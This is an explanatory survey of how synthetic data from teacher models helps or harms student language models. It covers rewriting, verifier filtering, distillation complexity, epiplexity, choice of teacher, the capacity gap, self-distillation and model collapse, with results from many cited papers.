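When a teacher model rewrites a page, most of the content comes from the page. That content is new to the student only if the student hasn't already learned the page. In many rewriting experiments, the student also trains on the original pages, so the gains need another explanation.

New inputs can help even when the student and teacher are the same model. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries. They then had it summarise all the articles and kept the summaries that were most predictable to the model. A new copy of Llama 2 trained on these did better than the first copy. The researchers credit this partly to the extra articles, which contained information missing from the first copy's fine-tuning data.

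The *BeyondWeb* paper compares training text based on source documents with text based on a teacher model's own knowledge. In each run, half of the training text was the same set of good web pages. The student averaged 46.7% when the other half was summaries of those pages by an 8-billion-parameter model, and 47.1% when it was Cosmopedia, which a much larger model wrote from its own knowledge. Repeating the web pages instead gave 45.5%. Apart from anything the summariser added, the summaries contained only what was already in the pages, so most of their benefit probably came from stating the content more compactly.

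### The judgement of a verifier

Suppose a teacher model writes 1,000 solutions and 30% are right. A good verifier passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, while a weak verifier passes 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Kept by the good verifier | 270 | 70 | 79% |
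| Kept by the weak verifier | 180 | 280 | 39% |

In general, if a is the share of solutions that are right, and the verifier passes a share t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the share right among those kept is

at / (at + (1 − a)f).

The verifier affects the share of correct solutions in the filtered data only through the ratio of t to f. Passing half as many correct and half as many incorrect solutionsLeaves the share unchanged but yields less data. The share also depends on the teacher's accuracy. If only 3% of the teacher's solutions were right, the good verifier would raise the share to just 22%.

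The verifier's decisions provide new information. Li and colleagues show that adding these decisions, S, to the existing training data, D, raises the limit on the trained model's knowledge from I(W; D) to I(W; D) + I(W; S | D). The extra term is zero if the verifier passes right and wrong solutions equally often. In translation, the extra information comes from the human ratings used to train the metric.

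Feng and colleagues worked out how good a verifier needs to be when a student learns to choose between two answers and has unlimited data. The student becomes perfectly accurate if the teacher's error rate is below

p* = 1 / (1 + f/t),

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above. For the two verifiers in the table, p* is 0.9 and 0.6. With a teacher that is wrong 70% of the time, the good verifier would therefore succeed and the weak one would fail. The threshold is the point at which half of the kept answers are right. In open-ended problems the wrong answers can differ from one another, so the right answer may still be the most common one at 39%.

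The researchers also showed that a model can produce good answers without being able to identify them. They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. An outside check can find accurate answers that the model does not rank first.

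A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In the news experiment, a fine-tuned Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but the summaries it selected trained a student about as well as randomly chosen ones. Stricter checking isn't always better either. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that filtering reduces random error but can add the verifier's own bias, so it helps only when the reduction is larger than the added bias. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) proves for linear regression that a tighter threshold can fail to lower the prediction error.

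### Removing errors

A teacher model can write text with fewer mistakes than the text it learned from. Suppose ten people translate a word, six get it right, and the other four each make a different mistake. A student that copies one of the ten at random learns a mistake 40% of the time. A teacher trained on all ten gives the right word a probability of 60% and each mistake 10%. If the teacher always writes the most probable word, it gets this word right every time.

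Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained a model on records of games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data when they sampled at a low temperature, a setting that favours the most probable moves. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) points out that this works only if the players' errors are uncorrelated. If six of the ten translators had made the same mistake, the teacher would repeat it every time.

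### Less variety for a small student to learn

Even correct human answers can be hard to learn from, because people answer the same question in different ways. A German translator might render "thank you" as "vielen Dank" or "danke schön". A student trained on both may produce "danke Dank", especially if it predicts each word independently of the others.

Non-autoregressive translation models have exactly this problem. They are fast because they write all the words of a sentence at once. Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, studied why such models learn so much better from another model's translations. They measured the complexity of a dataset as the average, over all source words x, of

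H(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is how often x becomes the target word y. If a word always has the same translation, its entropy is zero.

To make the variety obvious, they gave every English sentence a German, a French and a Spanish translation. A non-autoregressive model trained on all three mixed the languages within a sentence. The complexity of this dataset was 3.67. Choosing one of the three translations at random for each sentence lowered it to 3.30. Using an ordinary model's translations lowered it to 2.64, below even the 2.81 of the English-Spanish pairs alone.

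They then trained a basic non-autoregressive model on ordinary English-German data. With human translations it scored 11.4 BLEU. With translations by a single teacher, the score depended on how the teacher chose its words:

| Teacher's method | Complexity | Distance from human data | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.62 | 3.35 | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the top ten candidates | 2.41 | 2.93 | 14.6 |
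| Greedy decoding | 1.96 | 2.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 2.95 | 19.5 |

The teacher's knowledge was the same in every row. Random sampling probably also introduced more errors, since its output was furthest from the human data. But the other three datasets were about equally close to the human data, and the simpler ones still gave much better students. This may also partly explain why greedy translations beat selected ones for training new models on NewsPaLM.

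Another of their experiments separates ease of learning from information even more clearly. They repeatedly trained a new teacher on the previous teacher's translations. A student trained on the sixth teacher's translations scored 2 BLEU higher than one trained on the first teacher's, even though the sixth teacher's were further from the human translations. Each round could only preserve or lose information about how people translate, so the student must have gained because the text was easier to learn.

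Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, found that less varied vocabulary and a word order closer to the source both helped students match words between the languages. But in the 2019 experiments, stronger students did best with more complex translations, which lost less of the detail in the human data. Ordinary language models choose each word based on the ones they have already written, so they should need simplified translations less.

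### Computation that the student cannot do

Text can contain information that a reader has no practical way to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's classical theory, these messages contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited time could decode them. Decoding them adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the information usable.

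A teacher can do something similar with ordinary documents by writing out what they imply. A page that gives a ferry's capacity and its daily crossings implies how many passengers it can carry in a week, but a student may not work that out. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models usually generalise better from documents in their prompt than from documents they were fine-tuned on. The researchers therefore had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data improved generalisation.

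#### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Imagine describing a dataset X with a program that captures its patterns, plus the extra bits needed to fill in whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises the total length:

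|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this learner can learn from it. The second part, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to this learner. Endless repetition of "01" has little of either. Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity from a training run as the area between the loss curve and its final value. If the loss keeps falling for a long time, the model is learning a lot of structure.

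Finzi and colleagues' central claim is that computation can increase both quantities, though it cannot increase Shannon information. They tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. With rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the results were effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short programs, so the difference came from what the computation produced.

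The evidence for useful structure comes from such experiments. The paper's theorem on creating information covers only apparent randomness. It shows that a short random seed can be expanded into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from random digits, but a student would learn nothing from that string. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure helps with a particular task. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to models that write their own training data, and concludes that the data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model.

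None of this violates the data processing inequality. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improving language models but accepts that more computation can improve access to information without raising the limit on how much is available.

### Telling the causes apart

Most synthetic datasets could help in several of these ways at once. If one cause explains a gain, removing it should make the gain shrink or disappear:

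| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Teacher's knowledge | Use the student as its own teacher |
| Source document | Use only pages the student has already learned |
| Verifier | Keep the same number of outputs at random |
| Removal of errors | Compare with human data that has few errors |
| Less variety | Use several correct versions of each answer |
| Computation | Train a student that can work out the implications itself |

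Researchers often run the verifier test, which has shown gains from selection in translation and mathematics. The teacher's knowledge is harder to rule out as a source of gains. BeyondWeb trained one student on 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion tokens of continuations written by Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 46.2%, the same as a student trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. But Llama had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and BeyondWeb acknowledges that its continuations may have contained knowledge from the rest.

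Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained 300-million-parameter students on 200 million tokens of web text. Adding 32 rewrites of each page, also by Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the loss on new web pages from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much web text. Because the test was ordinary web text, practice with a benchmark's format can't explain this gain. Another method, which inserted reasoning that led from each part of a page to the next, matched training on 1.80 times as much web text. That fits the computation account, but the reasoning could also have brought in Llama's knowledge.

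Kim and colleagues argue that the teacher's knowledge doesn't fully explain the gain, because students five times larger gained even more from the same synthetic text. This is weak evidence, since the larger students had also trained on only 200 million tokens of web text and still had much less knowledge than Llama. They cite better evidence from an earlier experiment in which the teacher and student were the same model, so the teacher had no extra knowledge to pass on. Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own rewrites of a limited set of documents and improved on a test of facts.

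Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, also removed the source documents and the verifier. They had a 500-million-parameter Qwen 2.5 model write 5 million tokens without a prompt, then fine-tuned the same model on that text. The model improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, although the largest gain in mathematics soon faded. An equal amount of ordinary text did not produce the same gains. Text from larger Qwen models helped less than the model's own, so the gains did not come from superior knowledge. But a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained the same way did not improve at mathematics and got worse at code.

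The researchers suggest that the training brings out abilities the model already has but doesn't fully use, though they did not test this directly. Familiarity does not explain the results. Ren and colleagues had found that students learn better from answers that are predictable to them. But one set of the Qwen student's own text and one set of Llama's were about equally predictable to it, with average losses of 9.10 and 9.01, and only its own text improved its reasoning. Those losses correspond to a perplexity of more than 8,000, so much of the text was probably close to gibberish. None of the causes in the table easily explains why training on it helped.

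## Must the teacher be stronger than the student?

Small models rewrite web pages well, because the page supplies the content and the teacher mainly has to present it better. Answering questions or solving problems takes more ability, because the teacher has to supply knowledge or reasoning that the student lacks, but the model with the best test scores is often not the best teacher.

### How large must a rewriter be?

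Niklaus and colleagues had five sizes of Gemma 3 turn web pages into maths problems, then trained students of four sizes on each version. Half of every student's 21 billion training tokens were original pages. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Student size | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
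| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Every student did worst with the 270-million-parameter generator. Switching to the 1-billion one raised scores by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but larger generators added at most another 0.43, which is within the normal variation between training runs. The two largest also needed 5 to 10 times as much GPU time. Model family mattered more than increases in size beyond 1 billion parameters, since SmolLM2's text had scored about two points higher than text from a Qwen 3 model of the same size.

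The largest student learned as much from a generator one-sixth its size as from one four times its size. But the small generator wasn't really weaker, because it had already trained on far more text than the 21 billion tokens the student received.

Kang and colleagues found that the gains stopped at a larger teacher size. They had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite Common Crawl pages, then trained about 200 students of 1 billion parameters on mixtures containing up to 20% rewrites. Students trained on the 8-billion model's rewrites consistently had a lower loss than those trained on the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's rewrites were no better than the 8-billion model's for questions and answers, and consistently worse for Wikipedia-style text. The researchers suggest that the largest model's output may have been less varied or had unhelpful stylistic patterns,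 but they did not test this. Their runs were short, at 5 billion tokens, and they measured loss instead of benchmark scores, so the two studies' thresholds aren't directly comparable.

### When the rewriter adds content

Niklaus and colleagues found one clear exception, the prompt from REWIRE, which instructs the generator to work out what a page is for, plan an improved version and then write it. With this prompt, the student scored 13.29 when the generator had 270 million parameters, 13.72 when it had 1 billion and 14.58 when it had 4 billion. The researchers suggest that the prompt's many steps need a more capable model.

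Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced REWIRE in *Recycling the Web*, give a different reason for using a large model. They chose the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 because their method treats the page as a rough draft and relies on the model's own knowledge and reasoning to fill in gaps. The model added most when the page was short or contained loosely related items, as a product listing does. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the REWIRE team claims that successful rewriting requires large models, but the team's argument applies only to rewriting that adds content.

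A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the best 10% of the original pages scored 32.6% on MMLU. Doubling the supply of original pages raised the score to 35.6%, while adding an equal amount of rewritten text raised it to 44.7%. Knowledge from the 70-billion-parameter model that rewrote the pages could explain part of the gain. A closer match to the test's format could also explain part of it, because the team selected the rewrites with a classifier trained partly on instruction data. The main experiments did not test a smaller rewriter with the same prompt, so they don't show that the rewriter had to be so large.

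### Which models write the best answers?

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 models as teachers in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. In the main experiments, each teacher answered the same 100,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned small base models on the answers. They tested these students with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a GPT model judges whether the student's answer is better than one from GPT-4. The table shows how often, in percent, a student based on Llama 3.1 8B won. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for answer length.

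| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.7 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 16.2 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.4 | 16.5 |

Xu and colleagues found that a larger model is sometimes a worse teacher than a smaller one in the same family, which they call the Larger Models' Paradox. The table supports this only weakly. The smallest model in each family was the worst teacher, and the largest Qwen model was the best of all. For the sizes in between, the two tests often disagreed. Smaller students show the effect more clearly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama student learned from Gemma 2 27B instead of Gemma 2 9B, its AlpacaEval score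 fell from 10.6% to 9.8% and its Arena-Hard score from 10.9% to 8.5%.

GPT-4 was a surprisingly poor teacher. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on its answers to a second set of instructions scored 4.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 13.7% when trained on answers by Gemma 2 9B. The researchers suspect that the judge penalized GPT-4's shorter answers. If so, the gap reflects the judge's bias toward longer answers more than what the student learned.

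They explain the paradox by compatibility, meaning how well a teacher's answers suit the student. To predict which teacher would work best, they calculated

CAR = r / (1 + βL),

where r is the average score that a reward model, trained to imitate human preferences, gives the answers. L is the student's average loss on them before training, and β, set to 3, controls how much that loss counts. The resulting ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with the real one. But the reward score alone reached 0.871, and with a smaller reward model, adding the loss slightly lowered the average correlation, from 0.804 to 0.798. Compatibility may matter, but this measure of it added little.

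### More attempts from a cheaper teacher

A weaker model is usually cheaper to run, so the same budget buys more attempts at each problem. If generating a token costs compute in proportion to model size, and solutions are equally long, then

attempts by small model = (large model's size / small model's size) × attempts by large model.

Suppose a large model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and a model a third as big solves it in 25%. If the small model makes three attempts for each one by the large model, at least one of the three succeeds 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the time.

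Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared Gemma 2 9B and 27B as teachers. They took three solutions from the smaller model for every one from the larger, and kept those with the right final answer. At the lower of two compute budgets, the smaller model solved 11% more of the MATH problems and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem, but its correct answers more often came from faulty reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on its solutions still scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the larger model's. When each teacher wrote the same number of solutions, the larger one was the better teacher.

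The team repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. Pro's output cost $10.50 per million tokens and Flash's cost $0.30, so they could buy 35 solutions by Flash for the price of one by Pro. Students trained on Flash's solutions scored 10.9% to 31.6% higher, in relative terms, than those trained on Pro's. Pro was at a disadvantage because it had only one attempt per problem and solved 61.1% of them, compared with 81% for Flash. But even five solutions per problem by Flash, at a seventh of the price, produced better students than one by Pro.

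This strategy works best when wrong solutions are easy to identify and discard. When solutions weren't checked against the answer key, the larger Gemma model's were slightly better training data. Flash's solutions still beat Pro's, but two of the three students did better with five unchecked Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones.

### Choosing a teacher for long reasoning

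A weaker model can be the better teacher, even when each teacher supplies the same number of examples. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately on 31,600 examples from each of three reasoning models. With maths questions, the student averaged 44.2% over eight tests when QwQ-32B wrote the solutions, 41.6% when DeepSeek-R1 did and 30.6% when Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus did. The order was the same with programming questions. QwQ was a better teacher than R1 even though R1 itself outscored it by 8% to 23% on three of the eight tests.

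QwQ's solutions may have been easier for the student to imitate because both models belong to the Qwen family. Reasoning models also differ in how much they write. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), which compares a wider range of teachers, describes the solutions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as concise and R1's as more detailed. Phi's result may be poor simply because the student trained on its programming solutions hardly ever produced a usable program. That student scored 0.5% on programming tests.

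A student trained on QwQ's maths solutions scored higher in maths than one trained on R1's (71.6% against 64.8%), but lower in programming (10.9% against 14.9%). Guha and colleagues also tried several ways of removing bad answers, including checks by a GPT model. None helped enough to justify the examples lost, so in these experiments a better teacher mattered more than better filtering.

### The capacity gap

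Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher produces a better student up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. This effect is called the capacity gap. The student also matched the teacher's probabilities less closely as the teacher improved.

Their distillation scaling law predicts the student's loss as

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

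Lₜ is the teacher's loss, N is the student's size and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the results. Everything after the first Lₜ is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's. This gap shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, and grows as the teacher's loss falls.

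For example, suppose three teachers have losses of 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, and the student falls short of them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The student's losses are then 2.9, 2.7 and 2.8, so the middle teacher produces the best student. The real formula fitted the experiments to within about 1%. It is still an approximation, because it assumes that students always have a higher loss than their teachers, and some had a lower one.

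In this law, the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if they have the same loss. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher. According to Busbridge and colleagues, such a rule holds only when every teacher is trained with the most efficient split of compute between model size and data. Larger students need teachers with a lower loss, and the best teacher also depends on how long the student trains.

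These results come from students that copied a teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text, so the formula may not apply to students that learn from sampled answers, but the dependence on training may carry over. Du and colleagues found that students with 7 and 14 billion parameters did not learn long reasoning from 50 QwQ solutions. The students' size alone was evidently not the obstacle, because Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million examples generated by a later version of QwQ, and it solved 53% of the problems on the 2025 AIME.

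### Can a model teach itself?

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model. Finkelstein and colleagues tried it with PaLM-2 Bison, which generated the NewsPaLM translations. They fine-tuned the model on its own data and compared the fine-tuned version with the original, which had five example translations in its prompt. The table gives COMET22 scores on the WMT 2023 tests.

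| PaLM-2 Bison | English-German | German-English |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | 84.54 | 85.36 |
| Fine-tuned on its QE-selected passages | 84.77 | 85.81 |
| Fine-tuned on its MBR-selected sentences | 85.64 | 86.26 |

The MBR-selected sentences raised both scores by about a point. The gain appeared for both long and short passages and for every type of text in the test sets, although the training sentences all came from news.

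The new information came from BLEURT, the metric used to choose among PaLM-2's translations. Fine-tuning then made the model more likely to produce translations like the chosen ones on its first attempt. The team did not fine-tune PaLM-2 on its unselected output, so some of the gain could also have come simply from fine-tuning on translation. However, training on unselected output had lowered the score of the small self-taught model from 2023.

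The experiment had only one round, so the original PaLM-2 wrote all the training translations and the improved model wrote none. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that further rounds would probably bring small improvements, but they did not run any with PaLM-2, and a second round had made the small model worse. Each round is also limited to the differences in quality that the metric can detect.

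Bansal and colleagues found that self-teaching also worked for mathematics when they used an answer key to select the solutions. At equal compute, Gemma 2 9B learned more from its own MATH solutions than from those of Gemma 2 27B, with relative gains of 2% to 3.8%. The larger model also learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own.

### What makes a teacher strong?

A teacher that only rewrites existing pages needs to produce clear, varied text in a useful format, which models with 1 to 8 billion parameters can do. A larger model is worth using only when the teacher must add content that the page lacks. That content must be accurate and go beyond what the student has already learned.

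A teacher that writes answers and reasoning must solve enough of the problems, at an affordable price, in a way the student can learn from. Benchmark scores measure only part of this. A developer can learn more by having several candidate teachers answer the same few thousand questions, then training a copy of the student on each set of answers. A weaker teacher may produce the best student, especially if a reliable check can remove its mistakes. A model that teaches itself needs such a check, because the answers it trains on must be better than those it normally produces.

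## What happens when models keep training on model output?

In most of the experiments so far, a teacher model wrote text, a student model trained on it, and the process stopped. If the process continues, with each new model training on the previous one's output, errors can build up. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety model collapse. It occurs even in models as simple as a bell curve.

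### The simplest case

Suppose some measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², which measures how widely the values spread. In each round, someone fits a bell curve to n samples, draws n new samples from that curve, and throws the old ones away.

The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve that makes the observed samples most probable. Its mean is the sample average x̄, and its variance is

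s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

This estimate is slightly too low on average, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. An identity gives the size of the error:

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

The first sum on the right has an expected value of nσ². The average of n samples has variance σ²/n, so the last term has an expected value of n × σ²/n = σ². Subtracting and dividing by n gives E[s²] = (1 − 1/n)σ². The next round loses the same fraction of what remains, so after t rounds

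E[sₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ².

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With 10,000 samples per round, 99% is left.

These figures are averages over many repetitions, and a few in which the variance grew pull the average up. In a typical repetition with 100 samples per round, only about 13% of the variance is left.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every round. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves that the curve's variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, because random changes multiply from round to round. For example, a number that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value, although the two changes average to zero.

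The average can therefore hide the collapse completely. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, worked out a version in which the mean is known and only the variance has to be estimated. After T rounds, the expected squared error of the variance is

[(1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1] σ⁴,

which grows without limit. Yet the probability that the variance has fallen below any given positive value, however small, approaches 1. Nearly every repetition loses its variety, while a few very rare ones produce enormous variances that dominate the average.

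Rare items disappear in a similar way. If a phrase makes up a share q of the data, a sample of M items misses it with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. A phrase expected to appear once in the sample has q = 1/M, so its chance of being missed is again about 37%. A model that copies the frequencies in its sample will then give the phrase a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues show that this process always ends with a single item filling the whole dataset.

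### Do language models lose rare cases too?

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next model on these continuations. They repeated the process for several generations and ran the experiment five times.

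The later models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles when training included no original text after the first round, though they kept part of what the first model had learned. They became only slightly worse when each round included a random 10% of the original data.

The team used the first model to measure how probable each generation's text was. Later generations produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits a loss of unusual wording. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about the world's largest populations of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity.

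This is only indirect evidence that models forget rare facts, because perplexity doesn't show which facts are gone. Generating the text with beam search also made the loss worse than it had to be. Beam search favours probable text, so it would leave out rare wording even if the model had learned the original text perfectly.

### Replacing old data and adding to it

In the Gaussian example, each round discards the previous round's data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when the original data is kept and each model's output is added to it.

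They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts an output as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns the weights from T real examples, whose outputs contain random noise with variance σ². Each model then produces T new outputs with the same amount of noise. If these replace the old data, the expected squared error on the real task after n rounds is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

If they join the old data, the error is

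σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. It stays bounded because the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives, which divides the effect of its noise on the weights by i and on the squared error by i².

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers considered a third method, in which the latest model writes a completely new dataset each round, as large as the accumulated one would have been. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

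| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Larger datasets slow the damage, but only keeping the old data puts a limit on it.

To test language models, the team used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. They trained a new model from scratch in every round. The table shows the loss on held-out stories (lower is better).

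| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulated | Round 4, replaced | Round 10, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacement raised the loss for every model, and accumulation did not. The second row shows the effect of the sampling method. With replaced data, the loss rose far faster at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often. The beam search in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment similarly selects for probable text.

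The small improvement under accumulation doesn't mean that the synthetic stories taught the models much, since by round 4 a model was training on four times as much text as in round 1. In another run, the team started with a fifth of the stories, and accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Three passes over that original fifth, with no synthetic stories, did better, lowering the loss to 1.99.

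GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The result shows that keeping the original data helps, whoever wrote it, but provides little evidence about human writing in particular.

### Can 1% of synthetic data do harm?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) concluded, much more pessimistically, that larger datasets can stop improving a model even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic.

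They also analysed linear regression, but with a single round and a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

σ²d / n + p²c².

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the share that is synthetic, and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic source's answers and the true ones, leaving out the noise. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so the error cannot fall below p²c² as long as p and c stay the same.

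For a share of 1%, though, that limit is very low. If c² and σ² are both 1, the error cannot fall below 0.25 when half the data is synthetic, and the ordinary error reaches that level with four examples per input. With 1% synthetic data, the limit is 0.0001, and the ordinary error reaches it with 10,000 examples per input. The theorem is correct, but a developer would notice the effect only in a model that was already extremely accurate.

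In the paper's language-model test, training on synthetic stories from a small GPT-2 model slowed the improvement that came with more training data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but it had not stopped by the end of this experiment.

The two papers disagree partly because they assume different errors. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, each round adds fresh random error, which more examples per round would reduce. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic source is systematically wrong, and generating more data from it doesn't reduce the error. Real synthetic text probably contains both kinds of error. For example, a language model may misspell a rare name by chance during sampling, but it will repeat a misconception it learned in training.

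Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove a systematic error. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the best weight for these examples approaches zero as the dataset grows. This result assumes nobody can tell the good synthetic examples from the bad ones.

### Eight meanings of collapse

The papers also use the word differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions:

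| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | The model quickly becomes much worse on real data |
| Any rise in error | The model is worse than one trained on real data alone |
| Unlimited rise in error | The error keeps growing over the rounds, past any limit |
| Vanishing variance | The outputs become almost identical |
| Changed scaling law | More data helps less than it should |
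| Lost or merged modes | Whole groups of examples disappear or blend together |
| Lost tails | Rare examples disappear |
| Invented data | The model produces things the real source never would |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulating models collapse by the second definition, because their error is up to 64% higher than the first model's, but not by the third, which the team uses. The error in *Strong Model Collapse* has a limit, so it doesn't meet the third definition, but it clearly meets the fifth.

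Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), researchers trained image generators on a growing collection of real and generated faces. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The paper calls this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

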